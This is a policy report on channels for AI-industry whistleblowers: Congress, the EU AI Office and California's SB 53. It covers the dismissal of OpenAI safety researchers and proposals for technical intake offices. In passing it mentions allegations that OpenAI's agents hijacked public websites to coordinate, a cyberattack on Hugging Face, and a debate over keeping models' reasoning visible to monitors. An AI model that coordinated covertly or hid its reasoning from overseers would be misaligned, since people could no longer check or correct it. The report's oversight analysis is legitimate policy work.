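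He also planned to look into what he called "growing allegations" about the existential risk of AI, CyberScoop reports. In the letter, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) was first to obtain, he again pointed to public statements, citing experts' warnings "in the public domain" and three Anthropic researchers who had spoken out that week.

No confidential source for the inquiry has become public, and Hawley probably didn't need one. His office could still have received a tip from someone inside OpenAI, because an aide following the usual advice on protecting sources would base the letter on published reports and never mention the tip. A question about a document that nobody outside the company had seen would be stronger evidence of an insider, but it would also help OpenAI identify that person.

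Blumenthal wrote to Altman on the same day and also mentioned "new evidence," in his case that OpenAI's agents had hijacked public websites to coordinate. He also cited "reports" that the company had restricted independent auditing. Chris Van Hollen cited the Hugging Face attack, which was already widely known, when he asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to its safety information.

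Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, invited colleagues to a private briefing. People inside AI companies could speak more freely at such a meeting than at a hearing, but there seems to be no public account of who spoke or what senators heard. Insiders may have addressed senators directly, or the briefing may have covered little that wasn't already in the news.

### The three dismissals at OpenAI

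OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had all worked on AI safety there, as a result of a leak investigation. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and Wang wanted companies to keep models' written reasoning visible so that people could monitor it.

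OpenAI's security team called them into meetings in September and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni told the Journal that investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, of being the leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. Some of the chats had disappearing messages turned on. About a week later OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings.

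Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information. OpenAI and the researchers disagree about much of the rest:

| Issue | OpenAI's position | The researchers' position |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | They broke clear policies on sensitive information; it did not fire them for raising safety concerns | They acted in good faith, and contact with outside experts was part of their work |
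| Confidential information | They mishandled sensitive information | They never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company |
| Signal | The company had not approved its use, but this was not the only reason | Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice |
| Wang's access to an executive's email | The access itself was not a problem | She was told it was the reason; she had asked the company to remove it, and reported opening a sensitive email by accident |

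OpenAI publicly defended its decision on 9 October, in a statement covered by CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company also said it had found a "pattern of misconduct," but The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* notes that OpenAI gave no public details. The researchers say the company never told them in writing what information they had supposedly mishandled.

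The two accounts conflict less than they first seem to. Someone could remove every company secret from a document and still break a rule by sending it through an unapproved app. Balesni says he had permission to discuss a proposal on monitoring with Greenblatt and took out sensitive details before sharing it. METR had hired Greenblatt as a contractor for its investigation, and Korbak was working with him on it. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say the company was developing its policies for that investigation as it went along. An AI developer has good reason to protect its model designs, but outsiders can't judge whether firing the three was fair without knowing what they shared or which rule they broke.

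None of the three is known to have contacted Congress. They addressed their letter to OpenAI's internal oversight bodies, and they say they didn't tell the media about the dismissals. Casar has called them "apparent whistleblowers," but they say they were mostly doing their jobs.

Their case still matters to congressional investigators. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's inquiry, so he helped with work that Hawley cited two weeks after its publication. He says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside organizations. He has an interest in saying so, but if he is right, Congress could get less of the kind of published evidence it has relied on.

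The phone checks also complicate the House Oversight Committee Democrats' advice to use disappearing messages on Signal. Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI's leaders cited their use of that setting as a reason for firing them. An employee who follows the Democrats' advice may protect the contents of her messages but still look suspicious if her employer asks to see her phone.

### Casar's October letter

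Casar heard about the dismissals from the press. On 1 October, the day the Journal reported them, he said it looked as though OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers" and promised to send the company a demand for transparency, according to Common Dreams.

Casar sent the letter four weeks later, on 29 October. In it, he and 19 other House Democrats asked OpenAI to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November. Constantin reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and they wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. The letter included both sides' accounts of the dismissals.

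As of early December, OpenAI had made no known public reply to the letter. It may have answered privately, and Casar's group had no power to make it answer. In November the company announced agreements with four outside evaluators, including METR. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the evaluators will get "deep access" to its internal models and systems. The researchers had asked OpenAI to keep working with outside auditors, so the agreements meet part of their request. The agreements don't address Casar's questions about the dismissals, and OpenAI linked them to a voluntary White House accord, not to his letter.

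### How much came through a congressional channel?

Insiders' fears were still reaching Congress through the press in late November. More than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios about doubts over whether the companies could safely release future models. Mills (2026), in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*, reports that Senators Kelly, Schatz, Van Hollen and Sanders responded by calling for action. Some of those sources may also have spoken to congressional staff, but the senators were publicly reacting to a news report.

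The known routes look like this:

| Episode | How lawmakers are known to have learned of it | Known private contact with Congress |
|---|---|---|
| SEC complaint about OpenAI, 2024 | A copy sent to Grassley's office; press reports for others | Yes |
| Claims of rushed testing at OpenAI, 2024 | The Washington Post | None |
| Early warnings about monitoring at OpenAI | The New York Times | None |
| Coxon's resignation | His post on X and news coverage | None |
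| Evidence in Hawley's inquiry | Reports by METR and OpenAI, and public warnings | None |
| Sanders's briefing | A private meeting | Unclear, because the speakers aren't publicly known |
| Dismissals at OpenAI | The Wall Street Journal | None |
| Fears about unreleased models, November 2026 | Axios | None |

Only the 2024 complaint is known to have reached a congressional office privately before it became news. Going public has worked well for getting attention quickly. Casar, for example, responded to the dismissals on the day the story broke. A whistleblower who wants to stay anonymous can talk to a reporter, but the employer then learns of the disclosure from the newspaper and may look for its source, as OpenAI did in September.

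The table can't show how often AI employees contact Congress confidentially. A committee that handles a tip well may keep the source secret for years and cite only records it obtained elsewhere. Tips that lead to no action are even harder for outsiders to detect. The two OpenAI employees who worried about monitoring could have written to their Representatives in the spring without anyone outside those offices knowing.

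## Could any of these offices handle a technical AI safety report?

A committee's majority staff could handle some technical AI safety reports if they found help understanding them. An AI safety report is technical if evaluating it requires judging how a company built, tested, secured or monitored an AI system. Other congressional offices either can't accept disclosures or can't force a company to produce evidence. Even a well-staffed committee would struggle with a dispute over test results, and no committee can order a company to delay a launch.

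### How the offices do on seven tests

| Test | Member office | Committee, majority staff | Committee, minority staff | Ombuds office | Senate caucus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May it receive the report? | Yes, on any subject | Yes, normally within its jurisdiction | Yes, normally within its jurisdiction | No, it only advises House staff | No, only a member's own staff can |
| Can someone there understand it? | Rarely, as one aide may cover all of technology | Sometimes, as it has more specialists and can consult experts | Sometimes, with fewer people | Only the legal side | It has no known staff |
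| How fast can it act? | Days for a letter or statement | Days for a letter, often months for evidence | Days for a letter or statement | Quickly, but only with advice | It doesn't handle cases |
| Can it hide the source? | Usually, unless the details identify her | Usually, though more people may see the report | Usually, though more people may see the report | Yes, for an aide's inquiry | It has no known policy |
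| Can it compel evidence? | No | Yes, by subpoena | Not without the majority | No | No |
| Can it store hazardous detail safely? | Doubtful, as its systems are mostly for constituents' mail | Partly, as some committees have secure rooms for classified papers | Partly, if it can use the same rooms | It doesn't take disclosures | It has no storage of its own |
| Will it survive a change of party control? | Yes, while the Member stays in office | The files should, but the staff lose the subpoena | Yes, and its party gains the subpoena | Probably, if the House renews it | Probably, as both parties belong |

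Lawmakers can speak out quickly, but getting evidence takes longer. Hawley opened his OpenAI inquiry two weeks after METR published its findings on the Hugging Face attack, which was fast for Congress, and he gave the company 22 days to answer. But if Ruth, the hypothetical engineer whose company cut short a hacking test, wrote to Congress three weeks before the launch, the model would be out before the company had to answer a letter with the same deadline.

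Some reports could include details that would help someone cause harm, such as the exact prompts that make a model explain how to build a weapon, or the specifics of a software flaw that nobody has fixed. Congress has secure rooms for classified documents, but a company's test results usually aren't classified, and neither chamber appears to have published a procedure for handling hazardous material like this. The source can avoid most of the problem by describing the result and leaving out the method. Staff who read that "the model broke into a common type of office router in nine of ten attempts" can see why the matter is serious without learning how to do it.

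The change of control in January could help some whistleblowers. Lau and colleagues report that incoming chairs have promised oversight of AI companies, chips and data centers, among other subjects. A report that interested nobody in the autumn may interest the new majority, but probably only if the source sends it again.

### Who in Congress could understand the report?

No one seems to have published a count of congressional staff with technical training for 2025 or 2026, but people who work with them think the number is low. Samuel Hammond works at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that trains staff on AI policy. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, he describes a "dearth of technical talent overall, but especially on the right." He says aides come to him because their boss wants to do something about AI but has given them no other direction.

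One exception is Representative Jay Obernolte, who co-wrote the Great American AI Act and is a computer engineer with a graduate degree in AI, according to Saxena. An engineer could sensibly write to him even if his committees weren't the obvious choice. But from January he will need a Democratic chair's help to subpoena evidence.

TechCongress places outside technologists in Members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places them in Congress and federal agencies. A fellow who works in the office that received the tip is probably the safest expert to consult, because the report never has to leave the office. Transformer reports that critics object to some fellowships' links to the tech industry. Before showing a fellow Ruth's account, a chief of staff should ask where the fellow used to work, who pays the stipend and which companies the fellow might want to join next.

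GAO has the most technical staff of Congress's own agencies. Its Science, Technology Assessment and Analytics team, created in 2019, has grown from 49 people to more than 100. They cover every kind of science and technology, so only some of them will know much about AI. A committee could ask them in general terms how long a good hacking test takes, without mentioning a whistleblower. A formal GAO study would be riskier for the source, because analysts would normally interview developers and outside experts, who might guess what had prompted such a specific question. GAO generally has no right to see a private company's records unless the company does federal work.

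The Congressional Research Service employs about 400 policy analysts and attorneys, according to Legis1, a website that covers Congress. They keep questions from congressional offices confidential and could tell an aide which laws and agencies might apply to Ruth's case. The aide should still leave out the company's name and any detail that only a few employees know. The service's technical expertise in AI is less certain. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* reports that in June 2026 the service's director told a House panel that $1.6 million would help it hire AI-focused staff and obtain a confidential AI model. Fewer than 3% of the bill summaries the service had generated with AI met its standards, and the money was meant to improve its own use of the technology. It wouldn't pay for a team to check developers' safety claims.

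An aide in a hurry may turn to the AI companies instead. Transformer reports that their briefings make up for the lack of independent advice, and that Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million on lobbying last year, while Google spent $16.5 million and Meta $26 million. A developer's policy staff could explain a safety test well, but calling them might expose the source if the tip concerns their own company, and they have a reason to exaggerate the problem if it concerns a competitor.

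### Four kinds of report

How well Congress copes depends heavily on what the whistleblower says went wrong.

Congress is best placed to act when a company has misled the government. Suppose a developer told a committee in a letter that it monitored all its models during testing, but an employee knows of a memo showing that the developer had switched off monitoring for one of them. The committee already has the letter and can subpoena the memo. Staff can see that the two conflict without knowing how the monitoring worked.

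The employee also has better legal protection than most. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the research institute LawAI, explains that a federal law gives people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A congressional aide would presumably count as an official, but the employee should ask a lawyer before relying on that.

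Ruth reports that her company broke its own published safety commitment. Staff can establish the basic facts by comparing the promise of two weeks with logs that show four days. It is harder to tell whether the company did anything it wasn't allowed to do. Safety policies often leave room for judgment, and managers may say they had learned enough by the fourth day. No general federal law requires AI developers to keep their voluntary safety promises, so unless the company also deceived investors or customers, the committee might embarrass it but have no agency to send the case to.

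It is much harder to judge a claim that test results don't support what a company says about them. Suppose a developer reports that its model completed only 5% of a set of hacking tasks. An engineer says the testers gave the model ten minutes per task and none of the usual tools, and that a patient attacker would do far better. Both statements could be accurate. Staff would have to decide which conditions were realistic, and the best way to find out would be to rerun the test with access to the model. Congress can subpoena the original report and the testers' testimony, but it has no team that could repeat their work.

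This kind of report is harder for staff to check, and it can also put the source at greater risk. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) imagine a company whose evaluators find that a new model can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. The company releases it with safeguards that employees think are easy to get around, and misrepresents the test results in public. Bullock and Arnold consider it highly uncertain whether this would be illegal. If no law was broken and an employee who reported it had no good reason to suspect otherwise, the trade secret immunity wouldn't protect her.

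Congressional offices are least suited to reports of imminent danger. A committee may need several days to get a report to the right aide and confirm who the source is, and even then it can only ask the company to stop. If a model is helping someone attack a hospital's computers, the employee should call law enforcement first. California's law on advanced AI takes a similar approach. According to the copy published by Counsel Stack, a legal database, a developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency, about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

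A launch that is only likely to cause harm is harder to deal with. No police force has clear authority to stop a company from releasing software because criminals might misuse it, so a call from a senator may be as good as any other option.

### Why go to Congress anyway?

The best argument for taking even a difficult report to Congress is that the alternatives in the United States may be worse. Agencies can act only within their legal powers, and LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. An agency could believe everything an engineer tells it and still conclude that it has no authority to act, whereas a committee can investigate dangerous conduct even when it is legal.

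Congress can also make good use of a technical dispute without settling it. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in July 2026, would make developers of the most powerful models report safety incidents and submit to review by independent verification organizations. An engineer who explained how a company can choose test conditions that make a model look safe could help the people drafting that bill, even if nobody proved that her employer had done it. Most of the aviation whistleblowers influenced legislation this way.

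Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes that new laws are uncertain because one party will control Congress and the other the White House. But investigations don't need the president's signature, so Democratic chairs will be free to pursue a matter that agencies under a Republican president have left alone, and they may be keen to do so.

Political pressure can also work faster than any formal process. A company that expects subpoenas from the new committee chairs might decide that finishing a test is less trouble than responding to them.

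These are good reasons to bring Congress a dispute over test results when there are months to spare, but they are less persuasive in an emergency. No lawmaker is known to have stopped an AI launch with a phone call, and a company under pressure from Congress still makes the final decision. Someone with an urgent warning would do better to have a lawyer contact both a committee and every agency that might have relevant powers, all on the same day.

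### The EU's whistleblower tool

In November 2025, the EU AI Office opened a reporting channel for people who work in AI. The office is part of the European Commission and oversees developers under the EU's AI Act. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's (AIWI's) *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) calls the channel the first of its kind in the world. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, advised on the channel's policies, so it isn't a neutral judge.

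The tool deals with several problems that Congress has left to individual offices. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people with a professional connection to a developer can send a report and documents anonymously, and remain anonymous while using a secure inbox to follow the report's progress and answer questions. AIWI says three designated staff members receive all the reports and need the source's consent to share identifying information with third parties. The office promises to confirm receipt within seven days and report back on the results, normally within three months and at most within six.

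The AI Office can also do more with a report than it could when the channel opened. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the law's rules for general-purpose models, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the office can demand documents and, if those aren't enough, evaluate a model itself. A committee would need that power to settle a dispute over a hacking test. The office sent its first formal requests to developers in late August, some of them about safety, security and outside evaluations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

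The EU AI Office's technical staff is small for the job but larger than any staff Congress has for AI alone. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the office and the national authorities, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

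An engineer in California can use the tool, but it has serious drawbacks for her. The EU's protections against retaliation depend on having an employment contract under EU law. The American trade secret immunity covers disclosures to federal, state and local officials, so it apparently wouldn't cover documents she sent to Brussels. She also needs to pick the right form, because the AI Office has a separate complaints tool that requires identification. A three-month wait would be too long if her company plans to launch in three weeks.

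It isn't known how many reports the channel has received or whether any led to enforcement, so the argument for it is currently based on its design.

### California's law

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is more relevant to most AI employees. It requires developers that train the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a safety framework. A company that ignores its framework therefore breaks state law, and any employee who reports this to a government agency is protected from retaliation. If the two-week test was part of the framework, Ruth would have a much stronger case under this law than under any federal one.

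The law is less helpful when a company has broken no rule. Employees responsible for handling critical safety incidents may report a "catastrophic risk" to the state attorney general or a federal authority. But LawAI explains that the risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, and has to arise in one of a few listed ways. A cyberattack can qualify only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. Ruth is worried about people using the model to break into networks, so her fear may not count however large the damage might be. Contractors and outside testing firms have no clear protection.

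California law may not protect reports to a congressional office either. The state's general whistleblower law protects people who report lawbreaking to a government agency or give information to a public body conducting an investigation. A committee with an open inquiry seems to fit that description better than a Member office without one.

In California, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) and the attorney general can both receive reports, but neither has a full set of powers. Cal OES runs a portal where developers and the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents, according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Under the statute, Cal OES must review developers' reports but only "may review" those from the public. LawAI says that Cal OES has no clear power to make a company change its behavior, and that the attorney general has no clear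 mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law.

Technical knowledge is a weak point here too. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, say California's government has barely any AI expertise, although the attorney general's office has announced it is hiring an AI expert. They also cite an AIWI survey of employees at leading AI companies in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. They don't say how many people answered, and Koch founded AIWI, so the survey is only a rough indication of insiders' views.

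Starting in 2027, California's attorney general must publish an anonymized annual report on disclosures from employees whose jobs cover safety incidents, according to the statute text on Counsel Stack. Congress publishes nothing similar. The future of California's channel is uncertain, though, because Trahan's bill with Obernolte would affect state frontier safety laws. Her office told Saxena that those in California, New York and Illinois "would be federalized."

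### Is there a federal equivalent?

No federal technical body is known to run a reporting channel for AI company insiders. The closest candidate is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has the technical knowledge to assess a model. Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* says the draft Great American AI Act would write the center into law and have it develop voluntary guidelines and standards. Those changes would make CAISI more permanent but would not give it an investigative role.

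*July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a bill from Senator Mark Warner of Virginia that would create a voluntary system for reporting AI safety incidents. If the system relies on companies to report their own incidents, it will miss the ones they want to hide, where whistleblowers are most needed.

### What a dedicated office would need

The most detailed evidence on designing an office for AI whistleblowers comes from other industries. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) uses a random sample of cases from two public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. The study examines what encourages or discourages reporting, and deliberately excludes how an office should process tips.

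At least 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders, and between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation. Half made their first report inside the organization, but at least 83% made their last one to an outsider. In at least 40% of cases, and possibly as many as 83%, doubt that anyone would act was one thing that discouraged the person from reporting. The range is wide because many accounts don't mention the subject.

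The sample leans toward famous people whose reports succeeded, so these percentages shouldn't be applied directly to AI employees. For example, only 13% of the whistleblowers sought anonymity, but someone who stays anonymous is less likely to end up on a list of notable cases. The finding about trust is more useful for Congress, because an engineer who doubts that anyone will act has little reason to write to an office that promises no reply.

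Beri and Baker recommend anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation, advice for people who aren't sure whether to come forward, and enough staff to read what arrives. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in fiscal 2024, and an earlier estimate put the team that sorts them at 30 to 50 people, which is about 500 to 830 tips per person. An AI office would receive far fewer, but each one could take much longer to assess.

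They also recommend financial rewards for whistleblowers, and suggest a share of the penalty similar to or higher than the SEC's 10% to 30%. Congress can't easily copy this because it doesn't fine companies and so has no penalty to share.

Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, pay more attention to what happens after a report arrives. They say any agency that receives AI disclosures must have technical experts or ready access to them. They also recommend the EU's deadlines of seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to give substantive feedback, and want agencies to publish figures on cases and outcomes. Their guide lists members of Congress among those who should be able to receive protected disclosures, but it doesn't explain how a congressional office would meet these standards.

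The House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, which advises Congress, sets similarly high standards for whistleblower laws. Its *Best Practice Whistleblower Law Standards* calls for an independent fact finder, a deadline for completing the investigation, and a chance for the whistleblower to comment on the report. Because the standards are for laws, congressional offices don't have to follow them. But a committee investigation run by one party's staff, with no deadline, would fall well short of them.

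### A technical intake desk

One possible remedy is a small office inside Congress where people who understand AI would read technical disclosures, question the source and write a plain assessment for a committee. LawAI argues for something similar in the executive branch, saying that any federal AI whistleblower law should include a hotline or a designated office that can handle sensitive material securely. The Federation of American Scientists' *Creating a Science and Technology Hub in Congress* proposes a body that would connect lawmakers with technical experts, but it would provide research and advice rather than receive tips.

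GAO would be a more natural place for the desk than the Ombuds office. It already employs technologists, serves both parties and runs a hotline for fraud in federal programs. It doesn't need the House to renew it every two years. A single desk could also spot connections between complaints that separate Member offices would miss.

Money shouldn't be a serious obstacle. Congress once had a much larger body of this kind, the Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote about 750 reports before Congress abolished it in the 1990s. Transformer puts the office's final budget at $22 million a year, or about $45 million today, and quotes an estimate of nearly $100 million for a modern replacement. Five or six specialists would cost a small fraction of that.

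Hiring them would be harder. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put median total pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year. Congress can't come close to that, but it could exempt the desk from the usual pay limits, as Britain did for its AI Security Institute to attract experts.

The desk would be able to understand a report, but without subpoena power it would have to pass its assessment to a committee to act on. Someone would then have to decide which committee and which party should receive it. The simplest rule would be to let the whistleblower choose after the desk has explained the options.

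### Formal referral to an agency

Congress could instead require or encourage its offices to send technical reports to an agency, with the source's consent. This worked reasonably well in the aviation inquiry because the FAA had engineers and legal power over the manufacturers. No comparable agency exists yet for AI reports. CAISI has the expertise but no known power to investigate a company, and California's attorney general needs a violation of the law to act.

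That could change. Lau and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report from July that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator to vet AI models, with input from the industry. If Congress or the administration creates a regulator with its own engineers and the power to demand access to models, formal referral would become the best of the three remedies, particularly for disputes over test results. Until then, a rule requiring referral could do harm, because it would spread the source's story to more people and let staff feel that they had dealt with the problem.

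### Expert reviewers bound to secrecy

A committee could also recruit a standing group of outside experts who agree in advance to confidentiality. An aide with a report like Ruth's could then get an opinion within a day or two, instead of having to find an expert and negotiate terms as the launch approaches. The EU's scientific panel is much larger and has wider duties, but it shows that a public body can recruit independent experts before it needs them.

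The outside reviewers might have ties to AI developers or recognize Ruth's project from a description of the test. A secrecy agreement would give the committee grounds to remove a reviewer who talked, but that reviewer would still know who the source was. The committee should keep a record of reviewers' financial interests, show each reviewer only the technical question, and let the source object to particular reviewers.

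Sources can already get some of this help themselves. AIWI runs a service, Third Opinion, that lets insiders ask independent experts questions anonymously and without revealing confidential information. The insider and the service choose the experts together. An engineer who isn't sure whether four days of testing was enough could ask these experts first, then bring Congress a clearer account.

Recruiting reviewers is the easiest of the three remedies to start, because a committee could find a few volunteers without waiting for a new law or agency. An incoming chair who plans to investigate AI developers could have five or six ready soon after taking over in January. The committee should also hire at least one technologist who can read incoming tips, recognize what they are about and bring the evidence to the right reviewer.
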